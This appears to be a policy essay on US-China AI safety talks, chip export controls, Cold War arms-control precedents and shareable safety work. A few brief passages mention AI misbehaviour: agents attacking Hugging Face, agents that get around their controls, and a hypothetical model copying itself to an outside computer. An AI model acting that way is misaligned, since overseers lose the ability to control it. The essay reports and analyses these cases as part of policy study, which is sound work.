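The one new result came from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. By his account, Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and not to let it be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*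 (2026).

Bessent described the agreement in three ways in one interview, and each covers different things, so a written text would have helped. The table applies his three phrases, and the one from Lima, to three decisions.

| Wording | Ordering a nuclear strike | Starting an air campaign | A drone choosing a target in a war already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
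| Shenzhen: humans involved in "any military decisions" AI makes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Shenzhen: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Shenzhen: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Drones are the most important case in practice because both armies want faster machines. Pete Hegseth, head of the American defence department, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide and act before its enemies do. He supports the understanding but thinks commanders under pressure will rely on the machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

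"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision but can't have considered many of them. Neither government has offered the other a way to check compliance. Still, the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, and if both governments put Bessent's broadest phrase in writing, they would be promising much more than they did at Lima.

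### The Treasury's week

The Commerce Department released its remote-access rule on Sunday 15 November, Trump and Xi met on Thursday, and Bessent described the military understanding on Friday. Bessent's department, the Treasury, leads the dialogue with China. It also wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

When CNBC asked how the United States could win the race and also work with China on military AI, Bessent answered that the issue had "two very different" components. On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Of the chip rule, he said that "the remote access has been curtailed" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent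 says*).

Keeping safety talks separate from chip controls makes sense for the decision to start a war. The United States loses nothing if China requires a human commander to approve an attack, and China can do so whether or not it can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The separation makes less sense for the rest of the dialogue, because comparing methods for testing advanced models would also help China make more competitive ones.

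Bessent blurred the distinction himself in the same interview. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from them, but OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. He concluded that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was therefore using the danger to argue for winning the race, which gave China no particular reason to cooperate.

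The timing may owe more to a quarrel in Washington than to any plan for Shenzhen. Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been arguing in public about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Bessent said that the Treasury and three other parts of the government had wanted for months to blacklist it, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a clash with Beijing. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the way Commerce distanced itself from its own rule unprecedented and feared that the public quarrel would confuse companies, allies and China.

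A Chinese negotiator could reasonably interpret the week's events less innocently. The man who proposed shared testing had closed a route by which Chinese laboratories got the computing power they need, just days before meeting with the Chinese side. Sullivan's story about Geneva suggests how Beijing might interpret that.

Xi received Trump anyway. This is only limited evidence that tighter chip controls do not stop the two governments from talking about AI, because Xi had other reasons to go ahead. He was hosting the leaders of the Pacific economies, and the two countries' trade truce, already extended by two months, was due to expire in January. Outsiders cannot tell whether China would have agreed to more, or agreed to put it in writing, if the rule had come out in December.

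### "Chips for safety"

Some Americans favor a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its limits on AI chips and China would accept stronger safety measures. Domino Theory, a news site based in Taiwan, reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider such a trade. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that the United States should be willing to compromise on them because they did not prevent China from building powerful AI.

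Beijing has asked for looser chip controls since the Geneva talks, so Washington can offer something China wants. The Trump administration has already allowed H200 chips to be sold to China in exchange for a 25% cut. If it can grant an exception for money, it could in principle grant one in return for safety tests.

Singer thinks the United States should refuse, as it did in 2024. He is optimistic about talks mainly because China now takes extreme risks seriously for its own sake. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has developed its own tests for them, and an Anthropic co-founder said its results resembled his company's. If China wants to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic anyway, the United States would be making a concession for something it could have had without one.

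Singer would start with talks about testing. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release, while withholding any specialised biological knowledge and the prompts that extract sensitive data. American companies would advise their government on what to share and what to withhold.

However, it is unclear how far China would go without a reward. Its guidance on loss of control is still not binding, and Mallaby's bargain might change that. But the two sides of the trade are unequal. Washington might, for example, license 200,000 advanced chips in return for a Chinese promise to test every large model for help with biological weapons. American officials could not easily tell whether the tests were honest, and they could not take the chips back if they were not. Delivering the chips in batches would reduce the loss but not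 solve the problem, and each batch would help Chinese laboratories train the more capable models that the tests are meant to catch.

It is also unclear which chips China would accept. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips. He has an interest in making the controls look painless. But if he is right, only chips better than the H200 would tempt Beijing, and Washington is least willing to sell those.

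Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, would pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls. He thinks China sees talks mainly as a chance to win concessions, and that a larger lead would let the United States settle on good rules first and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic makes the related argument that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't refute its argument.

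Triolo doubts that the dialogue would survive a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying. He argues that such a strategy "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The week in Shenzhen went better than he might have feared, but it produced none of the technical exchange he was writing about.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips off the agenda, whether as reward or punishment. They propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to share knowledge rather than to negotiate. The talks would cover a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then do what it thought sensible at home, as both did over nuclear weapons at Lima. They borrow the idea of acting in "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie.

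The same rule would apply to the Americans. MacCarthy and Schonander warn them not to use safety talks to hold Chinese AI back, such as by pressing China to stop publishing its models' weights. They would welcome joint work on making open models safer. But almost all of China's leading models are open, and Beijing would see a demand to close them as an export control in another form. McGuire agrees that the talks should exclude export controls, but he wants them to produce agreements that constrain Chinese development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think that would require arms control between two governments that barely trust each other.

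Their proposal is the most workable of these, and it is close to what the two governments have done. But it leaves China without a designated forum for its grievance about chips. According to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips. As long as Bessent and He Lifeng run both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, a Chinese complaint about chips will reach the same people through either one.

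Some Chinese scholars are also ready to treat safety separately. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years after Geneva without another official AI dialogue. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which warned about misread cyber incidents. The centre also lists biological misuse among the dangers that benefit neither country, and wants communication channels kept open however intense the rivalry becomes.

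Both texts come from one institution, so they are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. Commentators cited by Asia Times expect Washington to tighten its controls whatever happens in the dialogue, and think this will only push Chinese companies to build their own chips faster. Someone who believes that has less reason to ask for chips in exchange for cooperation on safety, or to trust an American who offers them.

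## Do trade restrictions weaken multilateral safety agreements?

Washington and Beijing have kept talking about AI while chip controls have been in place, but they have agreed on little, and experts disagree about whether the controls are to blame. Some think restrictions destroy the trust that safety agreements need. Others think they help by giving the United States bargaining power and allowing more time for safety work. A third group thinks governments can handle trade and safety separately, as they did in the Cold War. The question also matters to other countries, because a multilateral agreement on the most capable models would achieve little without the United States and China, which build most of them.

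### China's demand for access

China set out its complaint in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text doesn't name the United States, but "unilateral coercive measures" is China's usual phrase for American sanctions and export controls.

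The timing also made the Initiative's target fairly obvious. The United States tightened its chip rules on 17 October, and China announced the Initiative the next day. The state newspaper Global Times covered the two together and reported the commerce ministry's protest against "unilateral bullying tactics". Chinese officials had presumably drafted the Initiative before they saw the new rules, so their complaint was also about the 2022 controls.

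The Initiative also contains much of what safety researchers ask for. It calls for testing based on a system's level of risk, for AI that people can review and trace, and for AI that "always remains under human control". The text doesn't make these conditional on access to chips. Two weeks later China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, so it evidently wasn't withholding its signature until the United States eased its trade restrictions, though signing required very little of it.

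China had also begun to restrict trade, and since August 2023 had required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. NCUSCR (2026), an American organisation that runs unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts, reports that Chinese participants described China's 2025 rare-earth controls as a response to American limits on chips and chipmaking machines. It adds that the goals of both governments' measures have been hard to assess, partly because officials may not understand the supply chains they are disrupting.

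### Do restrictions destroy trust?

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, thinks trade restrictions weaken multilateral safety agreements. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, written after the Paris summit, Fu (2025) said that American efforts to block China's technology were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She says Chinese experts worry mostly about harm from present uses of AI and danger from future systems, and she proposes geopolitical interference as a third safety concern. American companies lead in building the most advanced models, and Chinese companies lead in applying AI in the real world. She thinks the safest course would be to combine their knowledge, but that rivalry prevents this.

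A claim about atmosphere is hard to test, but Fu has kept asking for cooperation. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged countries to work together on catastrophic risks. That spring, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety. These appeals suggest that neither regards the damage as permanent.

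Xiao, of Tsinghua University, describes more concrete harm. American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and some may fear that joining a technical discussion will make it harder to travel or work abroad later. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US government released its remote-access rule four days before Trump and Xi met, ten weeks after Xiao's article.

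Xiao blames China as well as the United States. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Beijing had also not published an agenda for the talks it wanted. This distrust would probably have grown even without chip controls, because each government suspects the other's software as well as its trade policy.

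The clearest case of a restriction damaging safety work involves access to a model rather than chips, and it hurt America's allies. When the United States limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, the limits also applied to AI safety institutes outside the country, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The harm was direct, because institutes need access to a model to test it. The think tank argues that restricting their access "weakens the evidence base and trusted cooperation" that governments would need in a shared crisis.

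### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an organisation that appeals to countries with similar complaints. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). He warned an audience that included many delegates from developing countries that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

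A year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 members, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, Britain or any EU country.

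A Council of the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can let non-members attend as observers. The members were still deciding on the leadership when SESEC described the organisation that summer.

WAICO isn't yet much of a safety body, although its founding agreement calls for "safe" AI. Its priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and support the UN's work. None of these involves testing or limiting dangerous models. Xi's main offer at the launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

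The same article describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance "outside the United Nations system". That is somewhat at odds with Beijing's 2023 call for an international institution within the UN framework. But according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table".

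Xi used the launch to criticise American policy without naming it. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Xiao writes that some in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains.

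WAICO has mainly attracted countries that earlier agreements left out. Only four of its 37 members (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI testing institutes. If trade restrictions had split an existing safety coalition, one would expect WAICO to have drawn away more of the countries that had signed earlier agreements.

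Those countries' complaints are about much more than chip controls. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, warned that an imbalance in AI governance may undermine its legitimacy. A Chinese account published by Fudan University says a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and influence over standards. It also lists poor infrastructure, high costs and weak support for local languages. Most of these problems would remain even if the United States lifted all its export controls.

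Chip rules can still make China's argument more persuasive. In November 2026, the United States tightened licensing for chip sales to five countries, three of which (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) are founding members of WAICO. Nothing suggests that membership influenced the choice of countries. But an Indonesian minister who needs US permission to equip a data centre may well find China's language about equal rights more attractive.

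### Do restrictions buy leverage and time?

The most detailed public defence of chip controls as a safety measure comes from an AI company. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out an argument in roughly five steps:

1. Chinese laboratories have talented staff but too little computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
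2. Chinese companies have stayed close by getting around the controls and by "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the United States and its allies stopped both, American companies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
3. A safe lead would ease the pressure on companies to rush their releases and on governments to put off regulation.
4. The strongest models would then come from companies that take more precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
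5. China would be more likely to cooperate on safety with a country that was clearly ahead.

The claim about computing power is the best supported, and Chinese executives have made similar statements about their own shortage. The claim about release pressure is plausible but incomplete, since American companies also compete with each other. Even without Chinese competitors, Anthropic would still worry that OpenAI might release a better model first.

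Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in his ChinAI newsletter. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he doubts that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. He quotes a mathematical study of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, but the quoted sentence is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. A simple case of the study's model, with two teams that know each other's abilities, makes the disagreement clearer.

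Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress equals its capability minus *s*, and the team with more progress wins. The leader's advantage in capability is Δ. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

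Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. It will therefore hold back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ / *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the safety level is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, the safety level rises to 0.75, as Anthropic would predict. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.375, lower than before the controls.

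Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, and real countries don't compete in a single race with a clear finish. The model is useful mainly because it puts the two arguments in one formula. Anthropic's argument concerns the numerator and Fu's concerns the denominator, so both could be right.

Ding also objects to Anthropic's timetable. Anthropic expects AI to transform the balance of power by about 2028, so it wants to secure a lead now. Ding, who has studied earlier technologies such as electricity, thinks economies and armies will take much longer to absorb AI. In that case, China would have time to build its own chips and set up supply chains that American controls can't reach. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will improve massively within a few years. The objection is fair because a one-year delay matters far more if the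 dangerous period is short and close.

The argument about self-sufficiency also came up during the Cold War. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* points out that American "hawks" wanted strict technology controls against the Soviet Union, while their opponents warned that controls encourage others to develop competing products. There is some evidence for the warning. According to InfoCom, Nvidia told investors that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that this had helped its competitors attract more customers and developers. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on domestic chips years before the controls and still can't make enough of them. Both companies have a stake in the argument, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips and Anthropic wants China to have fewer.

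The United States can use chip controls as leverage for safety commitments only if it tells China what it wants. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Washington has never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success. The Trump administration has traded technology restrictions for rare earths and for a share of Nvidia's revenue, but it has so far refused a "chips for safety" bargain. The controls may have gained some time, but there is little sign that they have secured any safety commitments from China.

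### Can trade and safety run on separate tracks?

MacCarthy and Schonander think any further talks on export controls "should proceed separately" from talks on AI risk. Others on both sides agree that the US and Chinese governments can work on shared dangers without settling their other disputes. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that they can reduce shared risks while competing vigorously (commentary quoted in China Daily, 2026). An article on China-US Focus, a website for debate between the two countries, calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and recommends narrower work, such as exchanging information about accidents.

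The Cold War is the best precedent for how trade restrictions affect safety agreements. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris with no founding treaty. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. A member generally needed the agreement of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception.

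The same governments negotiated arms control throughout those decades, while CoCom's lists stayed in force. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and missile defences in 1972, abolished a whole class of missiles in 1987 and agreed in 1991 to make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an arms control agreement despite a controversy over sales of restricted technology. Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the US government pressed its allies to enforce the controls more strictly. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail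 Gorbachev signed the treaty that abolished their countries' intermediate-range missiles and let each country inspect the other's sites.

The rivals even shared some technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's nuclear test site to compare ways of checking its size. The experiment helped bring into force a treaty limiting the size of tests, which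 the two governments had signed fourteen years earlier.

Export controls and arms control were never completely separate during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter tightened technology exports and asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new missile treaty. The invasion damaged both trade and the treaty, so the treaty's troubles can't be blamed on the export restrictions. Similarly, if an AI safety agreement falters after new trade restrictions, a separate crisis may have caused both.

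### Where the Cold War comparison fails

CoCom's embargo and the nuclear treaties mostly covered different things. The Soviet Union could negotiate how many missiles each side should have while Western officials refused to sell it computers. With AI, Washington withholds the same chips that Chinese laboratories would use to train the models the two sides want to discuss. Any agreement to limit training would probably have to count those chips as well.

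By the 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so it could accept a limit near equality without giving up hope of catching up. American officials want a lasting lead in AI, so a Chinese negotiator may suspect that any limit on the most capable models is meant to make that lead permanent.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union sold the West little that the West couldn't replace, while China can now retaliate within weeks by restricting rare earths. Western governments also agreed on CoCom's lists of restricted exports together and changed them fairly slowly. The United States has written most of the chip rules alone and has revised them almost every year, so each round of AI talks is likely to begin soon after a new grievance.

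Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show what a data centre is computing, and a trained model can be copied onto a few hard drives. Nuclear negotiators also had more time. The first test ban came more than a decade after CoCom was set up, and the first limits on missiles came nine years after that, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

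The Cold War shows that rivals can make safety agreements while they restrict each other's technology. The restrictions may still have done harm, since nobody knows what the superpowers would have agreed on without them. The Cold War example is also less reassuring about agreements that limit computing power than about a narrow promise such as keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

### What safety work can rivals share?

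If governments want to cooperate despite their rivalry, they need to know which work is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four dangers. Joint safety research might:

- advance AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities, because some safety methods also make models more useful;
- help a rival catch up with the leader;
- reveal secrets about something else, such as the weaknesses of a country's power grid;
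- give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against each danger. The ratings are the authors' own judgments, not measurements.

| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
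| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols work best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Two governments might agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a company's safety plan should contain, or how well a company should guard its model weights. They could agree on that last standard without revealing their actual defences to each other. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs a protocol of this kind.

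Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. Suppose both governments promised to report every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the old Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. An inspector counts 10,000 H100 chips in a data centre. Each performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% efficiency. The whole data centre would need

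10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days,

to reach the limit. If it opened three months ago, the inspector knows that it can't have crossed the line on its own, without learning anything about the model it trained.

Bucknall and colleagues compare verifying AI agreements with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft but limits what they can see by using sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its owners protect the building, and a country that helps design a checking device could hide a flaw in it that lets that country cheat. They suggest developing such devices in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

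A test for weapons-related abilities is more dangerous to share because it is meant to uncover something new. To test whether a model can help make a virus, specialists need to know which steps are hard, and their questions can reveal those steps. Good testers also know how to get the best performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some products. A rival that learned such a technique from a joint test could use it to improve its own models. Even a list of scores might help a weapons programme judge how close it was to success.

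Rivals could still do some joint testing fairly safely, such as comparing how often models produce false or biased answers or how they behave in different languages. The British and American institutes test models for biological and cyber risks together, but their countries are allies. When Scott Bessent proposed in November 2026 that the United States and China exchange methods for testing advanced models, he chose one of the harder forms of cooperation to start with, unless he meant only general procedures.

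The ranking covers risks but not benefits, which the paper leaves for later work. The protocols that reveal least may also achieve least. For example, governments can agree on how to define an incident and then never report one. Politics can also distort protocols. The paper notes that Chinese companies have used an international standards body to promote rules that favoured them, though it calls such misuse the exception. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may reflect what Western experts would feel safe sharing more than what Beijing would accept.

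### How chip controls get in the way of verification

Export controls make verification harder in practice, although it looks promising in theory. Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, "especially if on-chip verification becomes a useful method". On-chip verification uses checks built into the chips. He concedes that the controls might still be justified, but wants their supporters to acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

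He doesn't spell out the mechanism, but a Chinese laboratory that had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American rules would be unlikely to let an American inspector count them, because the inspector's report could lead to sanctions. China's regulators have already alleged that Nvidia's chips pose security risks, including possible tracking and remote shutdown, so they would probably distrust an American chip that reported how its owner was using it. If Chinese companies switch to Huawei's chips, a checking device in Nvidia's chips won't cover them.

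Engineers might solve part of this problem. Some are working on devices that don't depend on a particular chip's design, which would let each country check the other's hardware without learning its secrets. The governments could also promise not to use inspections to enforce export rules. The United States would find that promise difficult, because an inspector might find smuggled chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security is looking for.

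### What the record can show

Both trade restrictions and international AI agreements have increased since 2022. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules in 2023. It joined the Paris statement about two months after the restrictions of December 2024, and accepted the incident channel just over three months after the United States limited foreign access to Mythos. These cases count against the claim that trade restrictions make agreement impossible.

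As AI became more capable, governments grew more worried about accidents and more eager to stay ahead, so they had reasons to sign safety agreements and restrict trade at the same time. The agreements were also weak, so there was little in them for a trade dispute to damage. This overlap is therefore not evidence that restrictions help agreements, either.

Scientific cooperation might be a more sensitive measure, but the figures end too early to show the effect of the first broad chip controls. American AI researchers write more papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country, and Bucknall and colleagues report that China became their most frequent foreign partner on AI safety in 2017. They leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends in 2022, the year the controls were introduced.

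China's record of suspending talks is better evidence. It suspended talks with the United States on climate change and several military matters in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. China is clearly willing to break off useful talks over a grievance. It complained about chip restrictions at Geneva, but it isn't known to have broken off an AI dialogue over them.

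Trade restrictions did not cause the biggest setbacks for multilateral agreements. The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris for reasons unrelated to China's anger over chip controls, and Trump has since rejected global regulation. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Chatham House wrote that even minimal global rules were a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. If the United States dropped its chip controls but still objected to global governance, most of the proposed agreements would still fail.

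Finding out how much the controls matter would require a more demanding proposal, such as mutual inspections of data centres. If China rejected it while the controls were in place and accepted it after Washington relaxed them, that would be good evidence that the controls had been the obstacle. Neither government is known to have made such a proposal.

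## Does mixing the two vocabularies help or harm cooperation?

A plan for joint inspections would need a text that both governments could sign. Mixing safety and security language makes that text easier to write, because states that fear different things can agree to the same words. But it causes trouble later, when officials have to act on a promise and find that they understood it differently.

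### What governments gain from mixed wording

Diplomats call deliberately vague drafting *constructive ambiguity*, a term often credited to Henry Kissinger. The United States and China relied on it when they announced diplomatic relations in December 1978. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which is closer to "recognises". Each government could defend its version at home, and they opened embassies a few months later. The wording postponed their dispute over Taiwan, which continues today.

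Using both vocabularies in an AI agreement lets countries interpret the same words differently. If a declaration promises "safe and secure" AI, a British official can think of bioterrorists, a Chinese official of social order and an American of stolen model weights. A text that favours one vocabulary can lose signatures. Britain complained that the Paris statement contained too little about national security, while Vance told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

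The word "security" may also win over governments that distrust "safety". Axios quotes Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, as worrying in February 2025 that people would see AI safety as a censorship issue, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. The renamed American institute still wrote guidance on AI agents that get around their controls, which partly supports the case for relabelling. Whether the label brings money is less clear, because the institute's budget is still small.

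Some dangers can be described in terms of both safety and national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a government that fears biological weapons purely as a threat to itself. That government might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for dangerous DNA. These measures would make other countries safer too. Similarly, if the US government made American companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

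Some states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of their own before negotiating the treaty that bans such weapons. The Soviet Union, however, signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Self-interest can lead a government to a safety agreement, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will keep it.

### What they lose

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree to tell each other about serious "AI security incidents". An American company finds that its model has copied itself to an outside computer, but Washington doesn't report it because nobody attacked anything. Then an American chatbot tells Chinese users that Taiwan should be independent, which China's national standard would treat as an *anquan* risk, and Beijing asks why it wasn't warned. Each government now thinks the other has broken the agreement, and each can cite the text to support its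 claim.

Security language may also lead to secrecy. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can classify information and decide who takes part in a programme. This is a theoretical point, not a finding about any particular agreement. The American institute's pause in publishing test results would be consistent with it, but nobody has shown that the national-security label caused the pause.

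Companies can use security language to argue against the rules that safety researchers want. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), treating AI leadership as national security turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend. The article cites company submissions on the US government's AI Action Plan, including Amazon's argument that "technological dynamism and open markets" would do most for both the American economy and national security. A safety advocate who adopts the word "security" to get a minister's attention may therefore end up strengthening the case for developing AI faster.

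Critics also fear that agreements will stop addressing rights and fairness, as the British institute dropped bias from its agenda, but this seems to happen when "security" replaces "safety" rather than when a text uses both. The UN resolution of March 2024 used both words and covered human rights at length. The New Delhi Declaration, which kept only "secure", didn't mention human rights.

### Naming a danger or naming an enemy

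Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans turn AI into a security issue. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the news outlets CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

*Threat-based* language identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. *Risk-based* language describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. The clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

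| Share of all coded passages | Biden's executive order, 2023 | Commission's report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report referred to China 696 times. A negotiator probably couldn't turn that kind of language into an agreement with China. But a government can evidently talk about security without naming an enemy, since in the 25 texts as a whole, "security" appeared together with "risk" 145 times and with "adversary" only 25 times.

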